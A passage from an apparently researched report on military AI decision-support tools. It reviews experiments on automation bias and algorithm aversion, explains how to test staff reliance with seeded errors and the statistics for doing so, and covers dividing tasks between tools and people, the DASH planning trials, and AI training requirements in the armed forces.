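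Error rates with a real tool could also be higher, because users of a tool that is right 95% of the time see few mistakes that would remind them to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and scored each person's background in AI by combining a short quiz, experience with programming and AI products, and how much the person had heard or read about AI.

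People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The chance rose to 25% among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% among those with the highest scores. For familiarity alone, meaning how much exposure to the subject people reported, the chance rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute this rise and fall to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Someone who knows nothing about AI tends to be wary of it. A beginner has seen it do impressive things and can explain roughly how it works, but has not yet learned where it goes wrong. An expert has seen it fail and knows which answers to check.

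The explanation is plausible, but the survey supports it only in part. The survey counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the peak is not necessarily a peak in mistakes. The results at the top of the scale also come from few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 got both quiz questions fully right. And the survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that a course would move anyone along the curve. The later finding that AI background did not predict errors is also inconclusive, because that model tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve.

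A unit should still test staff both before and after a short introductory course, because the course may make them more willing to follow the tool without making them better at spotting its errors. The section on training covers what the course should contain.

### Israeli personnel approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, is a much larger military study. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used for targeting. They then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

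Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants approved strikes more readily if a human intelligence officer, rather than the system, had supplied the information. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, calls this strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

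The researchers also tested the effect of giving participants more detail about the basis for a recommendation. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the second experiment showed three items of source data with each strike. Shereshevsky reports that the added detail eliminated the gap between the officer and the system. According to the abstract, such explanations also led participants to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

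An officer's approval rate does not show how accurately they judge recommended strikes. Suppose two officers each review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 rest on mistakes. One approves only the 80 sound ones, while the other approves 60 sound ones and all 20 mistaken ones. Both have an approval rate of 80%, although only the first judged every recommendation correctly.

The experiments therefore give good evidence that participants treated the two sources differently, but weaker evidence that they trusted the system too little. An officer who knows how intelligence analysts work, and has no record of a new system's accuracy, may reasonably prefer the analyst. Shereshevsky also reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias. This shows that participants did not favour the machine over the human, but they could still have approved too many strikes from both sources.

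The effect of the explanatory data is ambiguous for the same reason. If the system's recommendations are sound, raising their approval rate to that of human officers' recommendations prevents needless refusals. If some are wrong, the extra detail could make those more persuasive too. (The section on interface design covers civilian experiments on this.) A test could tell the two effects apart by including recommendations with known mistakes and counting approvals of those separately.

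The same reader's comment also lists personal traits associated with higher approval, including vengefulness towards the adversary and conservative politics. If that summary is accurate, approval reflects attitudes to the enemy as well as trust in the source. Schneier's post only briefly describes the research, which Shereshevsky himself calls a single study with clear limitations.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

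In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, deliberately showed users wrong outputs from vision AI, software that marks and names objects in a video image. The 81 participants were trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 short film clips in which a stranger appeared, in some with a rifle or camera and in others with a gun or phone, and they had to shoot or hold fire. The on-screen labels were correct in some clips, incorrect in others and absent in the rest.

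In August 2024, 54 trainees watched clear footage. The labels made no detectable difference, perhaps because the trainees could see everything for themselves. The team therefore darkened and blurred the footage and showed it to 27 other trainees in September.

| Labels on screen | Right decisions, clear footage | Right decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
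| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper presents these figures as covering the rifle-and-camera clips only, but they average out to its totals for all clips, so they probably cover both sets.)

With blurred footage, trainees did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, most likely by chance. Each kind of label appeared in about 108 decisions in that round, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. The result rules out a very large effect of the labels on this task, but not a moderate one.

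The trainees' worst mistakes involved the camera, which had an unusual shape. In the team's model, the chance of a right decision with clear footage was about 94% when the stranger held a rifle, but 32% when he held the camera. Correct labels might have prevented many of these mistakes, although the model showed no benefit from them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot, but their model implies that most trainees shot the person with the camera in the clear clips.

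Trainees also remained confident when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear. Asking staff how sure they are would therefore be a poor substitute for planting errors and counting how many they miss.

The instructions may have affected the result. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that the briefing for the same experiments warned trainees that labels could be wrong. Some trainees may have decided to ignore the labels altogether. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they see with their own eyes to information from an unfamiliar tool. The Australian result is therefore weak evidence about work such as using a chatbot's summary of a 300-page regulation, because a clerk has usually not read the original and so has no view of his own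 to prefer.

### Pilots choosing between two advisers

Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, put 37 student military pilots and 37 operational pilots through a simulated ground-attack mission. The pilots received information from a human and an AI system and had to choose which source to use. The researchers told them each source's reliability, which was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

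When the two sources were equally reliable, both groups preferred the human, and the experienced pilots did so more strongly. The researchers were testing whether older and more experienced people lean more towards automation, as some earlier work suggested, and found that they lean less towards it.

Preferring a person doesn't reduce accuracy when both sources are right equally often, but it is a mistake when the pilot chooses a person who is right 70% of the time over a system that is right 90% of the time. A unit that wants to detect harmful aversion should therefore look at cases where the tool is clearly the better source. The experienced pilots were also older than the students, so Marchand and colleagues cannot easily separate the effects of flying experience and age.

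### Why many scholars still expect rubber-stamping

Many scholars of law and ethics expect the human check on AI targeting to become a formality. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight. An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel took only a few seconds to approve targets from Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in Gaza.

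Shereshevsky objects that scholars have repeated this expectation so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He adds that they overlook research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the account of Lavender. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say that the claim about seconds was probably wrong, and that use of the system reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

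The experiments are evidence against the idea that military users always defer to machines. But they involved much less work than a targeting cell does in wartime. The West Point cadets identified ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched 12 clips. The participants didn't have 300 more cases waiting or a superior asking why the list was late. A person who weighs each recommendation carefully in a short experiment may stop doing so near the end of a long shift. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli participants acted differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

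Orders can also cause over-reliance, even when the individual has no bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. An analyst who then passes a wrong target is following instructions, and a survey of her attitudes would not reveal the problem. A commander cannot learn from these experiments how staff behave with a particular tool, workload and set of orders, and has to measure that locally.

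### Running a test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places in a tool's output to see whether users catch it. The incorrect labels in the Australian clips were seeded errors. A unit can run the same kind of test on ordinary staff work, and mainly needs a spreadsheet and some expert time to do so.

A test of reliance should start with one narrow task. Suppose clerks use a chatbot to summarise engineers' reports on roads and bridges. The tester collects 400 real summaries and has an engineer confirm they are correct. The tester then alters 40 of them, for example by raising a weight limit or removing the date of an old survey. It is best to copy mistakes the chatbot has actually made, because invented ones may be too easy to spot.

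A second person should then try to find each error with the documents and time a clerk would have. If a careful colleague cannot find an error, clerks cannot fairly be expected to find it either, and it should go in a report to the supplier instead.

Most of the outputs should be correct, because if half of them contain errors, clerks will soon become suspicious and check more than usual. One error in ten is a workable compromise, although many real tools make fewer. The correct summaries also let the tester count how often clerks reject good work. This count is needed because a clerk who rejected every summary would catch all 40 errors but be useless as a checker.

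Some of the errors should be omissions. The tester might remove the warning from an outdated database entry, or leave one vehicle in an image without a box around it. Omissions test for the kind of mistake that the West Point experiment could not measure.

Clerks should work at their usual pace and on their usual screens during a test. It is fair to tell them that tests take place, without saying when or which items are false. Tests are safest in an exercise with copied data. If the tester puts errors into live work, someone with the full list of them must remove each one before it reaches a real order.

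Where the task allows it, the tester should record the clerk's own answer before showing the tool's. The tester can then separate real refusals from cases in which the tool merely agreed with the clerk, a distinction that is unclear in the West Point figures. A comparison group also helps. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, for instance, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without an AI tool. If clerks who receive the same summaries under a colleague's name miss just as many errors, the errors are hard to spot and trust in AI is probably not the cause.

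### What 6 misses out of 40 can tell a commander

Suppose the clerks accept 6 of the 40 seeded errors. The observed miss rate is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%. With another 40 errors of the same kind they might have missed 3 or 10, so the tester should report a range as well. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range as:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate (0.15), n is the number of seeded errors (40) and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The interval is (0.198 ± 0.121) ÷ 1.096, or about 7% to 29%. The clerks may be missing anywhere from one error in fourteen to more than one in four.

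A perfect score needs the same caution, because catching all 40 errors in a test does not show that the clerks catch nearly everything at work. If their true miss rate were 7%, they would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

#### Telling 15% from 5%

Suppose the commander can accept a miss rate of 5% but not 15%. Six misses out of 40 suggest a rate above 5%, since the interval starts at 7%. But a test of this size can easily fail to show that the rate is above 5%. Clerks with a true miss rate of 15% would miss four or fewer out of 40 about 26% of the time, and the interval would then include 5%.

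With 70 seeded errors, the commander can treat eight or more misses as a failure. Clerks with a true miss rate of 5% would fail about 2% of the time, compared with about 84% for clerks with a true miss rate of 15%. If one output in ten has a seeded error, the test requires 700 outputs, which a large office could spread over several weeks.

Comparing two groups, such as clerks who have taken a course and clerks who have not, takes more seeded errors because chance affects both results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% in one group and 5% in the other, a unit needs about 140 seeded errors in each. Many units are too small for that and would do better to pool results with others that use the same tool for the same task.

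These calculations assume that each miss is independent of the others. In practice, one careless or overworked clerk may account for most of them. It is better to give 5 errors each to 14 clerks than 35 each to two. Even then the tester should allow for some similarity between one person's answers, by multiplying the sample by:

1 + (errors per person − 1) × correlation

The correlation runs from 0, when one of a person's answers doesn't help predict the next, to 1, when each person catches either all their errors or none. With 5 errors per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, so the 70 errors become 98.

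Results for one person are too uncertain to justify praise or discipline. A clerk who misses 1 of 5 seeded errors has an observed miss rate of 20%, but the confidence interval runs from about 4% to 62%. Using such scores against staff would also give them a reason to look for the seeded errors instead of working normally.

#### From a miss rate to errors at work

The miss rate does not by itself tell a commander how many mistakes get through. That also depends on how often the tool is wrong:

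errors that get through = number of outputs × share that are wrong × share of errors missed

Suppose the clerks handle 2,000 summaries a month, and an engineer who checks a random sample finds that 4% are wrong. That means about 80 wrong summaries a month. If the clerks miss 15% of them, about 12 get through, and the interval of 7% to 29% for the miss rate gives a range of about 6 to 23.

Twelve errors a month may be tolerable in newsletter summaries but not in bridge limits for 40-tonne trucks. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of error tested. Clerks who notice wrong weights may still miss cancelled regulations, so the tester should count each kind of error separately. The tester should also repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

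## Deciding which work to give the tool and which to keep for people

A unit can decide which work to give an AI tool by listing its tasks and asking the same four questions about each. The answers depend on the task as much as on the tool. A chatbot that drafts good award citations may be useless for predicting an enemy's next move, even though the user types both requests into the same box.

### Sorting the tasks

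The list should break each job into small pieces. "Write the monthly supply report" includes collecting stock figures, adding them up, describing the trend and deciding which shortages to raise with headquarters. A tool may suit the first three pieces but not the last. For each piece, someone who knows the work then asks:

1. How costly is an error? A clumsy sentence costs a little embarrassment, while a wrong bridge limit can cost lives.
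2. Can someone reverse the error before it does harm? A clerk can withdraw a draft, but nobody can recall a missile that has landed.
3. Can the user check the answer with the time and knowledge available? A clerk can compare a summary with a two-page memo, but cannot check a translation from a language she does not read.
4. Do the data fit the question? Last year's peacetime fuel records say little about next week's offensive.

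The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University offers criteria for judging decision-support systems. One is scope, meaning the uses and settings a system suits, because AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Forecasts of human behaviour also deserve less trust than forecasts that follow from physical laws. Another criterion is the data, which may be old, scarce or skewed, for example because the enemy is using decoys. A third is uncertainty that cannot be removed. Even a better model could not predict with certainty what the enemy will do, since the enemy may not have decided yet.

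The tool should not answer a question that the data do not fit. If the data do fit, the tool can handle work where errors do little harm and can be undone, and where someone can check a sample now and then. Where errors are serious but the user can find them, the tool can write a draft that a person checks before it goes out. Where errors are serious, permanent and hard to spot, a person should do the work, perhaps with a tool that fetches documents. These rules are only a starting point, because people may be bad at a task too. A unit that has measured how well both its staff and its tool do a task should give those results more weight than these rules.

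| Task | Cost of an error | Reversible? | Can the user check? | Do the data fit? | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award citation | Low | Yes | Yes, if the user knows the person | Only if the user supplies the facts | Tool drafts, supervisor corrects |
| Report to Congress | Moderate to high | Partly | Yes, but slowly | For figures, mostly; for conclusions, less so | Tool compiles and drafts, staff check figures and write conclusions |
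| Supply forecast | Low in peacetime, high in combat | Until the trucks leave | Yes, against later consumption | In steady conditions | Tool forecasts routine demand, planner takes over when the operation changes |
| Target nomination | Very high | No | Often not in the time available | Often uncertain | Tool gathers evidence, people nominate and approve |

The award citation is the easiest task to assign. The tool can draft it because the supervisor saw what the sergeant did and can correct a draft in minutes. But the tool has no record of the sergeant's actions, so the supervisor has to supply them and check that the draft hasn't added any.

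Reports to Congress take far more staff time. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had called its AI-assisted report the best it had written in five years. Glassman did not say which report it was, and the team was judging its own work.

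A stricter test on similar writing went badly. The Congressional Research Service tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to its director's testimony at a hearing, reported in FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met their standards*. Newer models may do better, and a summary that fails a publication standard can still be a useful draft. But the result suggests that Michael's five-hour figure excludes a lot of checking. If staff needed another 40 hours to verify the draft, the report would take 45 hours, which would still save 155.

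The main difficulty with supply forecasts is getting complete data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery as a promising use of decision-support systems, but reports that access to data was a bigger obstacle than software development. Much of the data is in individual units' slides and home-made spreadsheets, and a forecast that omits those files can look just as complete as one that includes them. Some supplies are also harder to forecast than others. A convoy's fuel use depends mostly on the trucks and the road, while the number of shells a battery will fire next week depends partly on the enemy. One advantage of forecasts is that users can later compare each one with actual consumption to see how wrong it was.

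A target nomination is a proposal to attack something. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that officers under time pressure can hardly verify such recommendations independently, and that these systems shape the available choices before a person sees them. An officer given a list of ten sites can reject any of them, but may never learn about an eleventh that the software left out. The data can also describe something other than what the officer needs to know, as the outdated database entry for the school at Minab did.

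The division of work between the tool and people needs to be reconsidered when conditions change. CSET recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context staff may use a decision-support system. A forecast that staff could safely leave to the tool in garrison may need a planner's attention on the first day of a war.

### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as identifying a vehicle in a blurred image or estimating when a part will fail. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much.

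Suppose a tool estimates a 5% chance that a damaged bridge will collapse under a convoy. The alternative is a four-hour detour. The commander should cross only if:

chance of collapse < harm from the delay ÷ harm from a collapse

Suppose the predicted risk of losing a truck and its crew in the crossing is 5%. If the commander considers that loss 50 times as bad as the delay from a detour, the highest acceptable risk is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%, and the convoy should take the detour. But if the trucks are carrying blood to a hospital that has almost run out, the commander may judge the delay to be ten times as bad as before. The limit then rises to 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, and the convoy should cross, even though the predicted risk is still 5%.

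Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They sort military work by how much data is available and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
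| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The targeting square is the misleading one because a machine can be given a clear goal, such as "Strike the enemy's naval bases," and still strike the wrong place if the address is wrong. The grid also leaves out how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could reverse it, so a unit still needs to ask the four questions.

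In war, this reasoning implies more demanding work for people. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that even junior personnel will have to judge whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and whether acting on it would serve the mission. They also expect opponents to attack this judgment with disinformation, or to change the problem once a machine is good at solving it. For example, an enemy who knows that software counts tanks may move troops in buses. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that wartime forces may lack the good data and clear judgment that AI needs to be useful.

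The economics behind this argument suggests that AI makes people more important only in some cases. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that prediction and judgment support each other only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In complex situations, the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it lets an organisation automate the decision. For example, once an army has written down exactly when to reorder tyres, a better forecast of tyre wear leaves the supply clerk with fewer decisions.

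Language models also make it harder to separate the two. If a staff officer asks a chatbot which of two routes a convoy should take, it will usually name one. That answer implies a trade-off between speed and risk that nobody in the unit chose. The officer can keep that judgment by asking instead for each route's length, condition and known threats, and then choosing.

### Comparative advantage

An officer's time is still worth using even if a tool is faster at everything, so it isn't enough for staff to keep whatever they do better than the tool, as people sometimes argue they should. Economists would instead divide the work by comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in the work that he or she gives up least by doing.

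Suppose an intelligence section needs to summarize reports and assess what they mean. Assume for now that the tool and an officer would do both equally well.

| | Summaries per hour | Assessments per hour | Summaries given up for each assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Officer | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The tool writes summaries ten times as fast as the officer and assessments twice as fast. Suppose the section needs three assessments in the next hour. If the tool writes them, it spends half an hour on them and has time for 30 summaries, while the officer writes 6, for a total of 36. If the officer writes the assessments instead, the tool can spend the whole hour on summaries and produce 60. The officer should write the assessments, because the section then gets 24 more summaries.

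This conclusion holds only if the tool's time is scarce. A human analyst who spends an hour on assessments can't spend it on summaries, but a unit can often run a second copy of a program. One copy could then write the 60 summaries while another wrote the three assessments in half an hour, and the section would not need the officer's output. Some planning tools already produce far more than any commander could read. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in a 2025 experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The scarce resource in such a unit is the attention of the people who check the solutions and choose among them (a later section covers the reviewer's workload).

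Differences in quality can also outweigh differences in speed. Suppose each wrong assessment wastes 100 hours of the unit's work, and the tool gets 10% of its assessments wrong while the officer gets 4% wrong. The tool would take about 17 hours to write 100 assessments, and its errors would waste another 1,000. The officer would take about 33 hours, and the errors would waste 400. The officer should write the assessments, even without a comparative advantage in speed. If the error rates were reversed, the totals would be about 1,033 hours for the officer and 417 for the tool, so the tool should write them. For important work, a unit needs to know both error rates before it can use the argument from speed.

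### The Nellis planning trial

DASH 3, an Air Force experiment held at an unclassified site in Las Vegas in September 2025, compared people and AI tools on military planning. Personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Six companies and one in-house team supplied the tools.

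*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the standard. "Valid" here means that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, and people often forgot or misremembered the contents.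 The company behind the best tool had reworked its copy of the documents, reformatting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form the software could use.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Henley gives no validity figures for the other tools or for the best human team, so a commander who buys an average tool cannot expect 97% validity. Writing plans was one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

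The 97% is also weak evidence that the tools had stopped making weather-related mistakes. In the previous experiment, DASH 2, tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while people wrote three in 16 minutes. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the tools' plans would not have worked. The general who described the errors called them subtle and said they were like using the wrong sensor for the weather. The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, and people introduced its effects by hand as airfield closures and delays.

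Even with these caveats, the trial is evidence that trained people do not automatically plan better in unfamiliar situations. It supports letting a tool write the first draft of a plan when someone has prepared the data well. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the tools' plans as roughly 80% solutions that gave her a starting point. The published figures do not show how much people then improved those plans.

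### Do people and AI do better together?

Many experiments outside the armed forces have measured how well people perform alone, how well AI performs alone and how well the two perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

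On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

It mattered a great deal which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments covered by the review shows the pattern on two tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

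| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI, and that people who are bad at the task overrule it in the wrong cases. If so, an experienced imagery analyst is likely to improve a classifier's results, while a clerk with no imagery training may make them worse.

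The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a piece of writing, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but the evidence was too limited to rule out zero effect.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers available by 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less data. AI programs also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks on their work were small.

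Part of the shortfall in both studies may come from picking the better partner after seeing the scores, which favours whichever one had good luck in that experiment. This matters most when the partners' scores are close, and probably does not explain a gap as large as −0.54.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the advice to split jobs into pieces, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. A military unit should therefore test the tool alone, the staff alone and both together on the same cases. If the tool alone does best, a human reviewer may still be needed for legal reasons, but the commander should not assume that the reviewer makes the output more accurate.

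### Which human advantages have evidence behind them

The usual reasons for keeping work with people are their knowledge of local context, their values, their responsibility and their ability to notice when someone has asked the wrong question. The evidence for these reasons varies widely.

Local context helps when it gives a person information that the tool lacks. The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 had such information, as does a supply sergeant who knows that a depot's records are always two weeks late. But the DASH 3 participants worked from the same documents as the tools, and half their plans failed. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, recommends cutting staff who produce information and keeping experienced officers who can challenge it. This recommendation follows from the evidence on skilled partners, but officers gain experience partly by producing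 information. A later section covers how they can lose their skill.

People have to supply the values because armed forces and governments, not software, have the authority to decide what risks are worth taking. That authority does not mean officers decide well. People often misjudge uncertainty, for example. *The world is more uncertain than you think* (2025) examined about 2,000 national security officials and found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident".

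*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the strategic choices of national security experts and language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but differed in individual actions and in how instructions changed their choices. The experiment shows that a model is a poor stand-in for a team of experts. It cannot show that the experts chose better, because nobody knows how the crisis would have ended. The models tested are also now several generations old.

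Responsibility also depends on law and organisation. A court martial can try an officer but not a program, and the prospect of trial may make the officer more careful, but it does not give him more time or better data. A commander who signs 80 target nominations in an hour has an average of 45 seconds for each and is responsible for all of them.

The ability to notice a wrong question has the least direct evidence. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machines do not understand why a prediction matters or when it stops mattering. This is plausible, but it was easier to accept in 2020 than it is now. The experiments above hardly test this ability, because the DASH organisers gave people and tools the problems to solve, and about 85% of the results in the 2024 review came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. In real cases, people have missed wrong questions too, including the staff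 who ranked the Minab site.

A unit can test this ability by including some tasks with a false premise in an exercise, such as a request to plan deliveries to a depot that closed last month. The tester gives the same tasks and documents to the staff and to the tool, and counts how many false premises each flags. If the staff flag 15 out of 20 and the tool flags 4, the unit has a good reason to let people frame the questions. If both flag only 4, the unit needs someone else to review the questions before either starts work.

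## Training users before they get access

Most American military users had access to an AI chatbot before anyone required them to take a course on it. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that when GenAI.mil went live, a banner told users which information they could share and reminded them to double-check the output. Online training was optional. By early February the platform had 1.1 million users. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to* reports that some people had by then warned that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told everyone to use it, apparently without rigorous training and evaluation first.

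### What armed forces require

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to complete a one-time online course of about 45 minutes by 31 December 2026. Those who joined after the order have 12 months from the end of their entry-level training. The course is optional for civilian employees.

The Marine Corps' mandatory AI course has interview-style segments in which experts discuss policy and military uses of AI, and a practical part with links to GenAI.mil, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). The Corps aims for awareness rather than technical expertise, and wants Marines to finish the course motivated to keep experimenting with AI in a "risk-informed" way. Marines who take the course on their own phone or computer can use a commercial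 chatbot for the practical part. This is harmless with invented data, but the instructions need to make clear that Marines must not enter official data.

The Corps enters each completion in the Marine's training record, so commanders can see who has finished. It does not appear to have published how many Marines have finished in total. The order does not require Marines to finish the course before they get access to AI tools. Terrill reports that Maven became available to every Marine command in October, well before the deadline for the basic course. The Corps plans to add intermediate and advanced courses in the fiscal year that began that month.

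The other services seem mostly to offer training without requiring it. About 500 sailors had taken the Navy's AI orientation class by May 2026, and an Air Force team of about 100 people was preparing basic AI training for everyone, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). At the Army's staff college, 130 students took an elective in which they built AI agents for their next units, according to the U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*. The National Guard leaves training to the states, according to National Guard Magazine's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* (2026). Michigan held a three-day workshop in January, and Lieutenant Colonel Kelly Ihme, who teaches at the Army War College, runs about two workshops a month for Guard units around the country.

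Outside the United States, the public rules are more general. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a principle in 2022 that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, but it does not specify a course. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations to make sure that staff who use AI know enough about it. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so France, Germany and other members decide what their soldiers must learn. None of these countries has widely publicised a compulsory course for all ranks like the Marines'.

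### Less frequent cybersecurity training

Official documents confirm that the US military has cut some of its cybersecurity training, although the new interval depends on the service. In the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), Hegseth ordered less frequent training on cybersecurity and on controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. He also told officials to remove Privacy Act training from the list common to all services. The Army's cybersecurity course had been annual, but the U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* (2026) changed cybersecurity and privacy training to once every five years for both soldiers and civilian employees.

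The Pentagon soon planned a different interval. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon eyes 3-year cyber training requirement, overriding new Army policy* describes a memo that sets a three-year interval for service members and keeps annual training for civilians and contractors. The Army said it would follow the new guidance once the Pentagon had finalised and issued it. A 2026 U.S. Navy message still describes the training as annual and holds commanders accountable for 100 percent completion. A soldier and a sailor who use the same chatbot may therefore receive data security training at very different intervals.

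The long intervals also delay new material. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515 ("Incorporation of artificial intelligence considerations into cybersecurity training")* (2025) gives the Pentagon until 18 December 2026 to add AI-related security risks to the compulsory course. A soldier who took the old version in early 2026 might not get the new material until 2031 under the Army's rule, or 2029 under the Pentagon's plan.

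Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer at the time, justified the cut by saying the Army had found no difference in cybersecurity outcomes between annual training and "less burdensome forms of awareness", according to DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement* (2026). He gave no figures. Even if he is right, the finding compares one kind of awareness training with another, so it cannot show that people would do as well with none.

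Commanders now have to decide what extra training their soldiers need. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told DefenseScoop that infantry and armour units would probably spend any spare time on their main job instead. He also said that online training works poorly without hands-on instruction, because uninterested people stay uninterested. Garciga dismissed the old annual requirement as box-ticking. They disagree about the five-year interval, but neither gives a reason to expect people to learn much from a course they click through.

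### Rules, usefulness and errors

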